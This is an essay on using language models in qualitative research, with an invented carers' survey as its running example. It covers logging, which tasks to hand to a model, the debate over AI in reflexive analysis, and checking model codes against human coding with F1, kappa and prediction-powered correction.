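Software can fill in most of the log entry for passage 31 automatically. It can record the time, model version, settings, prompt and raw output, as well as the code before and after each edit and the name of the person logged in. QualAnalyzer already keeps the prompt and each answer beside the passage, and MindCoder logs its users' steps and exports a codebook. Automatic logging is also more reliable than memory, because a researcher who fills in GUIDE-LLM the week before she submits her paper may not remember which version of the model she used in March.

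Only a person can supply the reason for an edit, so the analyst should spend her time on giving reasons. At 30 seconds each, explaining her decisions on 400 codes would take three hours and twenty minutes, and she would probably write only "fits" for many of them. Explaining only the 40 codes she changes would take 20 minutes. The tool could also ask her to explain 20 randomly chosen codes that she accepted, which would take another 10 minutes and give an auditor some evidence that she read the accepted codes too.

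Researchers tend to treat long forms as a formality. GUIDE-LLM's developers cut their first list from 29 items to 14, partly because experts kept asking for a shorter one, and they concede that people can still reduce any checklist to box-ticking. Kempny and colleagues report the same complaint about COREQ, along with the worry that standard items oversimplify interpretive work. A reflexive researcher could complete every technical item and never mention that the model's first list of themes changed how she read the interviews, even though a paragraph about that would help her readers more than the temperature setting would.

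The full log also contains the carers' own words, so the team usually can't publish it. The notes to GUIDE-LLM ask researchers to state whether participants explicitly agreed to analysis by a language model, and where the data went, because a provider may keep or inspect prompts even if it does not train on them. The team needs to explain this to the carers in plain language before the interview. Government departments also have to separate what they can publish from what they must keep, and the UK government's public transparency record for Consult, its tool for analysing consultation replies, is one way to do this.

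Someone inside the organisation then has to read the part that stays private, though not all of it. If 5% of the 1,200 entries have a fault, such as an edit that contradicts its stated reason, an auditor who reads 60 entries at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty entry. At two minutes per entry, this takes two hours.

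## Which tasks analysts will hand to a model

A log can show whether a person or a model proposed each code, but the team has to decide beforehand which of them should. A common answer is that the model describes the data and a person interprets it. Nguyen-Trung and Friese (2026) take roughly this position, according to Glessmer's (2026) summary, *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*. They let the model help with the "what" of an analysis, such as summaries, quotations and contrasting views, and leave the "how", "why" and "so what" to the researcher. *No life, no understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that AI agents were useful for audit trails and quality frameworks, but that interpretation remained human work.

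### When grouping is already interpretation

The division is hardest to apply when someone has to decide which passages belong together. Here are four invented remarks from the carers study, grouped in two ways. The council runs the library.

| Remark | Grouped by topic | Grouped by who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| "My daughter fills it in for me." | Getting help | The family |
| "The lady at the library sat down and did it with me." | Getting help | Council staff |
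| "I do the form at night once Mum's asleep." | When people fill it in | The carer |
| "I do it Sunday mornings with a coffee, it's no bother." | When people fill it in | Nobody |

Both groupings are accurate, but the researcher's theme of unseen work depends on keeping the remarks about the daughter and the late nights together, and the topic groups separate them. If the model sorts the remarks by topic and the researcher only names the groups, she will probably tell the council about sources of help and times of day, and the model will have made an interpretive choice in a step that seemed clerical.

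Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, distinguish topic summaries from themes built around a shared meaning. Glessmer quotes their example, in which "good experiences of healthcare" is a topic and "validation of my personhood" is a meaning. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* found topic summaries even in articles that described their method as reflexive, so people substitute topic summaries for themes without help from a model. *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* repeats Braun and Clarke's test that a theme is a topic summary if someone could have written it before analysing the data. By this test, *getting help with the form* is a topic summary, because anyone who had seen the interview questions could have written it.

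Analysts can still treat some tasks as descriptive. Glessmer, who is wary of AI in qualitative analysis, likes the idea of using a model to find a remark she half remembers. A team with a finished codebook can also more safely have a model sort data into codes, because the team made most of the interpretive choices when it wrote the definitions. A reflexive researcher never has a finished codebook, because her codes can change until the end of the analysis. *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* argues that combining descriptive and interpretive thematic analysis is incoherent, but acknowledges that others disagree.

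Nguyen-Trung and Friese try to avoid the problem by dropping line-by-line coding. They argue that people code because they can't hold a whole dataset in working memory, and that a model doesn't need to imitate this. Instead, the researcher questions the model about the interviews, checks its answers and decides which patterns are meaningful enough to call themes. This gives her more influence over the grouping, but only through the questions she thinks of. If she asks who helps people with the form, the model will again group the daughter with the librarian.

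### What researchers say they would delegate

Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, asked 16 qualitative researchers how much of their coding they would give to AI. Eleven were graduate students and five did user research in industry. They tried a prototype that suggested themes in interviews about HIV surveillance, then read short descriptions of three arrangements and ranked them:

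- human-only coding, with no AI
- human-initiated coding, where the researcher codes and AI reviews the result
- AI-initiated coding, where AI codes and the researcher reviews the result

The last column below follows from the other two, assuming that everyone ranked all three.

| Arrangement | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 7 | 5 | 1.9 |
| AI-initiated | 5 | 4 | 1.9 |
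| Human-initiated | 4 | 7 | 2.2 |

Human-only coding, which Puranik and colleagues call the most preferred method, received the most first-place rankings. It also received five last-place rankings, and its average ranking was about the same as that of AI-initiated coding.

Efficiency, ownership and trust explained most of the participants' preferences. One participant expected AI to cut a four-hour task to two. Human-initiated coding was not expected to save that time, because the researcher would code everything, have the AI review it, and then check the AI's review. Participants also doubted that AI understood the context of a study and worried about where confidential transcripts would go.

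Participants' sense of ownership led them to different views on whether the researcher should code first. One rejected human-initiated coding because "I do not want the AI to check my work." Another preferred it because going through the data first made her feel more ownership of the results. A researcher can feel in charge because she made the first pass or because she makes the final decision, and a tool that offers only one of these will put some people off. Participants often valued disagreement with human colleagues, but several resented the idea of being corrected by software.

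All five industry researchers preferred an arrangement with AI, so the seven who preferred human-only coding were all academics. Five people are too few to support firm conclusions about industry, but the difference would make sense if user researchers mainly need a usable answer by the end of the week and doctoral students also need to learn how to analyse interviews.

The study is better evidence of how researchers see their job than of what current models can do. Its prototype used topic modelling, an older statistical method that finds words which tend to occur together, and participants ranked written descriptions of arrangements they had not worked with. Puranik and colleagues also acknowledge that seeing the prototype's themes first may have shaped participants' idea of what AI would do.

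In *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues (2025) asked 15 researchers in human-computer interaction to sketch how they had coded a recent project and to explain what they enjoyed, what they found tedious and where AI might help. Almost all were open to using AI, most of them under certain conditions, and one saw no use for it.

Some tasks were both tedious and enjoyable. Participants said applying a codebook was one of the most time-consuming tasks, but nearly half found it satisfying. Some found discussions with other coders frustrating, while others thought they were the best part. One researcher said coding had helped so much with the analysis that they would not want to give it up. Automating whatever takes longest may therefore remove the step in which some analysts do most of their thinking.

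Participants worried about confidentiality, false output, bias and losing touch with their data. One objected that researchers learn and apply categories differently over time, while AI does not. Guba gave a similar reason for asking that change be traceable rather than absent. Participants wanted tools that could run offline, let them adjust the AI's influence, and show an explanation or example for each code.

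Kirsten and colleagues sorted the participants' ideas into 15 roles for AI at three levels of involvement. The examples from the carers study are invented.

| Involvement | Roles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | None at all; technical chores; help with the software; productivity tool; training new coders | Transcribe the interviews |
| Moderate | Mediating between coders; validating; refining the codebook; analytics; suggesting codes; sparring partner | List passages that two coders labelled differently |
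| High | Drafting with human feedback; working subject to approval; handling easy cases alone; taking over a step | Apply a finished codebook while the researcher reads a random sample |

No participant wanted to automate a whole analysis, though some would delegate a complete step. Kirsten and colleagues use the framework to describe the options and don't recommend a level. A team can use several levels in one project.

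The levels measure how independently the AI acts, not how much it affects the findings. A "sparring partner" at the moderate level might suggest that carers hide their difficulties, which could change every theme in the report. At the high level, a model that applies fixed codes to thousands of one-line survey answers might change very little. Even the minimal level includes summarising and translating, and a translator of "I said fine" has to choose whether the carer sounds content or resigned. For each task, a team should also ask whether the model will be deciding what a passage means or which passages count as alike.

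Kirsten and colleagues found no clear link between experience and willingness to use AI, but their sample included only three senior researchers, so they could easily have missed a link. An earlier study they cite found senior researchers more reserved.

### What researchers did with a working tool

People may behave differently once they have a tool and a deadline. In the DeTAILS study, Sharma and colleagues watched 18 researchers, a third of them novices and a third experts, each analyse 30 Reddit discussions from a familiar forum of their choice. Everyone worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single session of just over two hours.

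They finished in about 33 minutes, whereas Sharma and colleagues say manual analysis typically takes seven or eight hours. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough because nobody analysed the same discussions by hand. One participant said that in a real study she would spend about a week checking the output, which could use up much of the time saved.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the tool's suggestions with what participants kept, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when items are missing or surplus. The median score was 0.96 for the initial codes. The score for themes was 1.00 in every session, so by this measure all 18 participants kept the themes the tool had proposed.

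This is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which participants stressed that they kept analytic authority. The themes may have been good, especially since participants had already corrected the codes beneath them. Participants may also have been tired, or reluctant to reopen work that looked finished. The tool gave them little reason to reopen it, because it applied changes in codes to the themes but not changes in themes to the codes. We can't tell from the score which explanation is right, but it does show that being allowed to change a theme is weak evidence that anyone considered changing it.

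Most of the thinking participants described was about the AI. When the carers researcher checks an output, she asks whether the quotation supports the code. Deeper reflexivity would mean asking why she keeps noticing hardship, and whether her father's trouble with council forms is part of the reason. In the abstract of an early version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues reported that the tool "prompted reflexive engagement with AI outputs". In the later version, which covers the same 18 people, they conclude that it mainly supported verification and fell short of deeper reflexivity. One participant did reflect on herself, saying she felt lazy and undeserving of the title of researcher.

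The later conclusion is better supported, but the study had no group that coded by hand. People coding thirty Reddit discussions in two hours might not have done much self-examination without AI either. Sharma and colleagues suggest that future tools should label the AI's contributions, let analysts switch the AI off at each stage, and give them a place to write about their own position and analytic choices.

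### Who codes first

Doing the same tasks in a different order can have different effects. Suppose the researcher has 1,200 passages to code. She needs one minute to code a passage by hand, 20 seconds to review a model's code and one minute to resolve a disagreement. She disagrees with the model on a quarter of the passages.

| Order | Time | What she has coded before seeing the model's codes |
|---|---|---|
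| Model first, then she reviews | 11 h 40 min | Nothing |
| She codes a tenth, then the model codes the rest and she reviews | 12 h 30 min | 120 passages |
| She codes everything, then compares with the model as second coder | 25 h | All 1,200 passages |

Working alone would take her 20 hours, so the model saves time only in the first two arrangements.

The risk of anchoring, which experiments on human review have measured, is greatest when the model goes first. Puranik and colleagues also cite a study of the tool CoAIcoder, in which AI suggestions made coders faster and more consistent but risked "shallow agreement", where people accept the suggestion without interpreting the passage themselves.

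Coding a tenth of the passages first takes her only 50 extra minutes and gives her ideas of her own to compare with the model's. It also fits existing habits, since some of the teams that Kirsten and colleagues studied built their first codebook from about 10% of the data. One DeTAILS participant asked to do the initial coding herself before the AI added to it. But a tenth can miss rare themes. If only 12 of the 1,200 passages show carers hiding their trouble, there is more than a one-in-four chance that a random tenth will contain none of them, and she will then depend on the model to point them out.

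The second-coder order is slow, but the disagreements it produces can be useful. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions. The human analysts had dismissed a pupil's personal anecdote, but the AI counted it as evidence for an argument, and the disagreement made the analysts reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research and picked a favourable case, so we can't tell how often this happens. Even so, the model prompted people to question their own assumptions, which DeTAILS rarely did.

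This order resembles the human-initiated coding that Puranik's participants liked least. Some might mind it less if the tool listed the differences between the two versions without marking either as wrong.

### The case against any use in reflexive research

In all three orders, the model's codes enter the analysis. Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and two colleagues (2025) object to this in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*. Their open letter appeared in *Qualitative Inquiry* on 18 December 2025 with the names of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries.

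The letter rejects generative AI "in all phases" of reflexive analysis, including initial coding. Its title and abstract limit the rejection to reflexive approaches, but De Paoli points to its broader statement that qualitative research "should remain a distinctly human practice". A team using a codebook could reasonably wonder whether that includes them. Another position paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* (2025), opposes using generative AI in qualitative research generally, on the grounds that the risks outweigh the benefits. That argument could weaken if models improved, whereas the letter's argument depends much less on how good they are.

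The letter's first premise is that models cannot make meaning, because they predict text statistically and understand neither the world nor the language they produce. If this is true, and reflexive analysis consists of making meaning, then a model can't do reflexive analysis. That doesn't rule out a researcher using one, just as she can use a search box, which makes no meaning either, to find every mention of the word "fine". Ruling out all use requires another premise, that every phase in which she might use a model consists of making meaning. The four remarks about the form support this premise for coding and grouping, but they give much less support to a ban on using a model to look up a half-remembered quotation.

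In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) compare generative AI with the qualitative analysis software that researchers already use. They think generative AI can legitimately support analysis if the researcher leads the work closely. The comparison works for retrieval, but a model also writes codes, whereas older software mostly stored codes that people had written.

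Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, argue that these models can be useful without understanding text. Models represent words according to their context, so they can connect passages that express the same meaning in different words. A researcher could also ask for rival readings of an excerpt, or for cases that contradict her theme, and judge the results herself. A signatory could still object that the model's readings will shape the researcher's own.

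De Paoli replaces the question with one modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine thinking, asking whether an artificial system could produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He counts the person who prompts the model as part of that system. Researchers can test this, but the answer would not settle the dispute, because Braun and Clarke reject the idea that coding can be accurate. For the same reason, Goh's figure of 96% agreement between AI and experts in the classroom study doesn't refute the letter. One reader commented under his article that the signatories' argument seemed conceptual rather than empirical.

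The second premise is that this kind of research is a human practice. If we grant this, the quality of the model's output no longer matters. If the council promised the carers that somebody would listen to them, a model's summary would not keep that promise, however accurate models become.

Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning and reflexivity but thinks they don't justify rejecting all use of generative AI. She would focus the debate on epistemic authority, or who has the standing to decide what the findings are, and distinguish analysis led by AI from practices led by people. This distinction seems more useful than one between using AI and not using it. But the DeTAILS participants had authority over the findings throughout and still kept the proposed themes, so a team would need some evidence that its researchers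 exercise their authority.

Nguyen-Trung and Friese reply, in Glessmer's summary, that reflexivity has never required isolation, since researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues. That is true, but a researcher who asks a colleague where an opinion comes from can get a better answer than a model's rationale. Ibrahim and colleagues propose "technological reflexivity" as a partial remedy. The researcher assumes that the model is biased, finds out what it tends to amplify or mute, and records how her prompts steered it. She also analyses part of the data herself and compares the results.

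Goh raises a different objection, that a ban leaves many people unheard. The classroom researchers estimated that two assistants would have needed most of an academic year to analyse the transcripts without AI. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to know what the pupils said, though it is less persuasive to someone who thinks being heard requires a human listener.

The third premise concerns harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content for AI companies, many of them in the Global South. The letter, as quoted in Glessmer (2026), *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, describes this objection as more ethical than methodological, but connected to the other two. The connection is sound because a team has to weigh the harm against what the model legitimately contributes to the analysis, and if it contributes nothing, even a small harm is unjustified. Taken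 alone, the premise applies as much to codebook studies, or to drafting emails, as to reflexive research.

Greenhalgh accepts that there is environmental harm and calls for governance in response. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that generative AI includes small, open models that researchers can run on their own machines. These can use less energy, but the objection about labour remains, because a team that downloads a model still benefits from whatever work went into making it.

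As of early December, the five people who wrote the letter do not appear to have published a rejoinder to the 2026 replies. The nearest thing is an earlier online post. According to De Paoli, Deborah Lupton, one of the five, used it to answer comments on the letter with the phrase "AI Worship: the new Religion". The post doesn't address the distinctions made in the later replies.

### What evidence could settle

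Some of these disagreements are about facts, and researchers could make progress on them.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do people interpret less when they start from a model's codes? | Fact | Having similar researchers analyse the same interviews in different orders |
| How much energy and hidden labour does a project involve? | Fact | Measurements and disclosure by suppliers |
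| Would anyone analyse these interviews without AI? | Fact, different for each project | The team's budget and timetable |
| Do models miss meanings that people find? | Partly fact | Comparing readings, once people agree on what counts as a miss |
| How much harm is a better or faster analysis worth? | Values | Argument, informed by the measurements |
| Must a person do the coding for the research to be reflexive? | Purpose | A decision by researchers, and perhaps by the people they interview |

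The last question is the main reason the sides disagree. Someone who wants a reliable list of the carers' problems can accept any method that finds them, but a researcher who thinks the research consists of one person trying to understand another has no reason to accept a model as a substitute, however good its list is.

The two positions lead to different requirements for a tool. A researcher who accepts the letter needs software that stores, searches and links codes written by people. Programs such as NVivo and MAXQDA now include AI features, so she also needs a switch that turns these off for the whole project. The indicator is a log with no requests to a generative model during the analysis.

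A researcher who accepts the replies needs more features, which are harder to check. The tool should let her write her own notes and code some passages before it shows any suggestions, offer more than one way to group the passages, and search for cases that contradict her themes. It should also mark who proposed each theme and be able to run on a local model. One indicator would be the share of themes for which she recorded an alternative and why she rejected it. This would come closer to MindCoder's aim of having people interpret rather than validate, though a hurried analyst could invent the alternatives afterwards.

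A team should decide which tasks to give a model before anyone starts using it. A researcher who begins by hand can bring in a model later, but once she has read the model's themes, she can't read the interviews without having those themes in mind.

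## Checking the model's output against human coding

When a report says that people validated a model's codes, it may mean only that someone scrolled through them and noticed nothing odd. To measure how often human coders disagree with the model, people have to code a random sample without seeing the model's codes, then count the differences.

Suppose the council follows up the interviews by asking carers an open question about the online form, and 2,200 reply. A model marks whether each reply mentions help from another person. The researcher and a colleague draw 200 replies at random and code them separately to measure how far they agree, then settle their differences by discussion. The figures in this example are invented.

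The human coders have to work from a random sample of replies. If they chose the replies that looked difficult, the model would seem worse than it is. They also have to code the sample without seeing the model's codes, so that those don't influence their own.

The team should not use the 200 replies to write the prompt either. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) suggest dividing the hand-coded texts into three parts: 10–20% for drafting prompts, 40–60% for choosing between the finished prompts, and 20–30% for the score that the team reports. If the researcher tried ten equally good prompts on the same 200 replies, the one that scored best would probably look two or three percentage points more accurate than it was. At these proportions, a final sample of 200 requires 670 to 1,000 hand-coded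 replies in total, which is a lot for a small team. A team that does not compare prompts can skip the second part.

Fang and colleagues also want the team to decide in advance how much agreement it needs, based on how it will use the codes. A target chosen afterwards is likely to be whatever level the model reached.

### From two sets of codes to F1 and kappa

Suppose people give one reply the codes A, B and C, and the model gives it A and B. Precision is the share of the model's codes that people also gave, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the people's codes that the model found, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

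F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model that gave the reply all 20 codes in the codebook would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.15, so its F1 would be only 0.26.

The same measures work for a single code across many texts. Here are the results for the 200 replies:

| | Model: mentions help | Model: does not | Total |
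|---|---|---|---|
| People: mentions help | 52 | 20 | 72 |
| People: does not | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Precision is 52/60 (0.87), recall is 52/72 (0.72), and F1 is 0.79. The team should report all three, because F1 alone would not show that the model misses more than a quarter of the replies that mention help.

Cohen's kappa takes account of agreement by luck. The people and the model agree on 172 of the 200 replies, or 86%. But people marked 36% of the replies and the model 30%, so if both had marked replies at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.36 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.70, or 55.6%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

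kappa = (0.86 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.68

This matters most for rare themes. If 2% of replies mention a theme, a model that never detects it still codes 98% of replies correctly, but its recall and kappa are both 0. Kappa is also less stable for rare themes, because changing a few codes can change it a lot.

### How well people agree with each other

Whether a kappa of 0.68 is good depends on how closely two people agree. If the researcher and her colleague reached 0.70 before discussing their codes, the model's codes match theirs about as well as their codes match each other's. If they reached 0.90, the model is missing something both of them can see.

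A single coder can't provide this comparison, and her codes are not ground truth. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that when a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both answers.

Earlier studies mostly scored models against one set of human labels. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from 11 datasets. They chose password-protected datasets to make it less likely that the answers were in the model's training data. GPT-4's labels were generally good, but their quality varied a lot between tasks, even within one dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly a reason to test each task separately.

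Nakamura and colleagues compared newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with three researchers. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The researchers and 13 models then coded the texts from the same written instructions. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two coders. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed more with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

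The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched a person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed. When the researchers rewrote one codebook to make its instructions clearer, agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models came close to that level, though two of the small ones got worse.

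This is good evidence that recent models apply written instructions about as consistently as careful people who have only those instructions. It doesn't show that the models match a trained team, because the three coders deliberately skipped the practice rounds and discussions such a team would have. The researchers also drafted the codebooks with GPT-5.5, which may have suited the models, although the main findings held for three studies with their original codebooks.

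*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a more formal comparison. It compares the model with each human coder in turn, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model qualifies as a replacement if it wins at least half of these comparisons.

Using a second model in place of the second person saves time but is risky, because language models can make the same mistakes. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) had language models label tweets by US legislators as civil or uncivil. They compared the five best set-ups in pairs and found that, on average, 52% of the tweets that either set-up got wrong were wrong in both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 13%. All five disagreed with the human label on 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total.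 RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that the researchers had trained on human labels, matched the human label on 182 of those. It may have recognised incivility better, or it may have learned the coders' habits. Either way, a unanimous vote among language models can't replace the human sample.

Disagreement among models is more useful. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, models disagreed most about texts that people also disagreed on, so the researcher could look at where models disagree to find replies that her codebook doesn't settle.

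### Good agreement, wrong conclusion

A model can agree well with human coders overall and still mislead the council if its mistakes fall mostly on one group. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 older carers and 40% of 1,000 younger carers mention getting help, but the older carers do so less directly, as in "my daughter sees to all that". The model finds 95% of the younger carers' mentions and 70% of the older carers', and never codes a reply as mentioning help when it doesn't. It codes 93% of the replies correctly, and its F1 is 0.90. But in its results, 38% of younger carers and 28% of older carers get help, so the council may decide that older carers manage better alone. Collecting more replies would make this false gap look more certain without correcting it.

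Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this problem with 10,000 medical records and a drug whose true effect on side effects was 1.0 on their scale. A coder that was 85% accurate and made random mistakes produced an estimate of 0.62. Two coders that were about 94% accurate, but made most of their mistakes in one patient group, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. They then had eight models relabel news reports from a published study of Russian state television. The original study found that officials were mentioned more often with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that finding.

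In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such errors are by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and the model's labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

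| Type of error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B (smallest Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall error rate | 31% | 50% |

The overall rate averages the first row with the sum of the next two. Drawing conclusions at random would have given about 62%.

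A high F1 did not prevent these errors. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The error rate was also unrelated to how well human coders agreed, and models that passed the alternative annotator test could still lead to wrong conclusions. Anyone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced one.

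The 31% figure should be interpreted with care. The researchers counted any change in statistical significance as an error, so a p-value that moved from 0.049 to 0.051 counted even if the estimate had hardly changed. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. The researchers also compared the models with three kinds of random guessing, but not with a second team of human coders, who would have changed some of the conclusions too. On the other hand, they removed texts on which the original coders disagreed, so ordinary data may be harder to code.

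The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones can make the same kind of mistake. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used their tweets to compare incivility in the two parties. The human labels suggested that Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats. All ten combinations of language model and prompt, including some with GPT-5.5-mini, suggested the opposite, and eight of those results were statistically significant. On a different task, about negative campaign adverts, the best models reproduced the human result without correction. A team can't tell whether its model will reproduce the human result until it has coded some texts by hand.

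### Correcting the model's count

The hand-coded sample can also correct the model's results. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced one method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. For a simple percentage, it takes the model's average on the uncoded texts and adds the average difference between people and the model in the coded sample:

estimate = model's share in the uncoded texts + (people's share − model's share) in the sample

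In the carers survey, the model found a mention of help in 30% of the 2,000 uncoded replies. In the sample of 200, people found 72 cases and the model found 60, a difference of 6 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 30% gives an estimate of 36%.

The formula works even though the model is biased, because the sample measures the bias. It needs only the 12-case difference, which is 20 missed cases minus 8 surplus ones. But the missed and surplus cases also affect how certain the answer is. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

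variance = (variance of the model's codes / number uncoded) + (variance of the differences / number coded)

The model's codes are 1 for 30% of the replies and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. The differences are +1 for the 20 missed cases, −1 for the 8 surplus cases and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 28/200 − 0.06², or 0.136. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.21/2,000 + 0.136/200, or about 0.00079, and the standard error is 2.8 percentage points.

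The human sample alone would also give an estimate of 36%, with a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64/200), or 3.4 points. Using the model narrows the 95% range from about 6.7 points either side to 5.5. Without the model, people would have to code about 290 replies to get the same precision. The two estimates match only because the model found help in 30% of both the sample and the uncoded replies. If it had found help in 34% of the uncoded replies, the corrected estimate would be 40%.

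A refinement gives the model less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = people's share in the sample + weight × (model's share in the uncoded texts − model's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, even when the model is biased. In this example the best weight is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 2.6 points.

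The correction can give imprecise estimates when the model is poor. In one test, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera hand-labelled 10% of the tweets and used a related method to correct the party comparison. This removed the bias, but the 95% range was wider than the range from the hand-labelled tweets alone, by 84% with the worst model and 20% with the best. Combining three models brought it down to about the same width, so the language models saved no human work for that question.

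Baumann and colleagues similarly found that corrections greatly reduced false differences across their tasks. But the rate of missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with simply mixing human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between the two kinds of error. The team should therefore calculate the estimate with and without the model, and use the model only if it narrows the range.

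Even a good correction fixes only the total. The council can say that about 36% of carers mention help, but it doesn't know which replies the model missed, so it shouldn't use the model's codes to decide whom to phone. The 36% is an estimate of what these two people would have found if they had coded everything. If both overlook the same kind of reply, the corrected figure will leave those replies out too.

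### How many texts to code

The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for samples of different sizes drawn from the 2,200 replies, assuming the model's error rates stay the same.

| Replies coded by people | People alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 800 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

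These figures treat the replies as a sample of a larger population of carers. If the council only wants to describe the 2,200 people who replied, the errors are somewhat smaller.

A team can start by deciding how precise its estimate needs to be. Suppose the council would act differently at 30% than at 40%, and so wants to be within about 5 points. People alone would have to code about 350 replies, but with the weighted correction 200 are enough. At a minute per reply, that saves each coder two and a half hours. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that when the uncoded set is very large, the model reduces the coding needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between its codes and people's. Here R² is 0.48, so the saving could approach half. The team can get a rough estimate of R² from a pilot of perhaps 50 replies.

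The precision of the check depends mainly on the number of texts coded, rather than their share of the total. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had people label 1,000 of about 98,000 social media posts, citing simulations in which about 1% was enough when coders agreed well. A sample of 1,000 was reasonable, but 1% of the carers' replies is 22, which would give a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

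Comparing groups takes more human coding, because the model's bias may differ between them. In the example with older and younger carers, the team could code 100 replies from each group and correct each percentage separately. The estimated gap between the groups would then be uncertain by about 8 points either way, compared with about 14 using the human codes alone. That would be precise enough to cast doubt on the false ten-point gap, but not to detect a real gap of five points.

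Recall is even harder to estimate for rare themes. If 2% of replies mention a theme, a random sample of 200 will contain about four cases. If the model finds three of them, its recall is 75% in the sample, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The team could instead code all the replies the model marked, perhaps 44, and a random 300 of the other 2,156, counting each of the 300 as about seven replies. This gives the exact precision of the model's marks but only a rough estimate of how many cases it missed, because each missed case found among the 300 adds about seven to the total.

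An uneven sample like this is fine as long as the team knows each text's chance of selection and weights the texts accordingly. Fang and colleagues recommend a balanced sample so that common codes don't dominate the score, but it needs the same weighting before anyone uses it to correct a percentage. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that coding the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest texts for convenience makes the correction invalid, because nobody can work out the weights. With interviews, the sample should also include many speakers, because two hundred passages from five carers reflect those five more than carers in general.

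### When there is no single correct code

All these calculations assume that each reply either mentions help or doesn't. A carer who writes "my daughter's always here anyway" may or may not mean that the daughter helps with the form. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range in such cases. Suppose the coders find 30 of the 200 replies ambiguous, and 56 of the other 170 clearly mention help. The share mentioning help is 28% if none of the ambiguous replies count and 43% if they all do. With a range that wide, the team should probably revise its codebook before coding more replies.

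The range still rests on the assumption that most replies have a right answer under the codebook. Reflexive researchers reject that assumption for their own work, so neither F1 nor kappa can measure the quality of that work. If a researcher reads the interviews and concludes that carers absorb the burden of the service, a model with an F1 of 0.9 against her codes has closely reproduced her reading, but that doesn't show that her reading is good. The correction formula doesn't apply either, because there is no true share of passages belonging to the theme for it to estimate.

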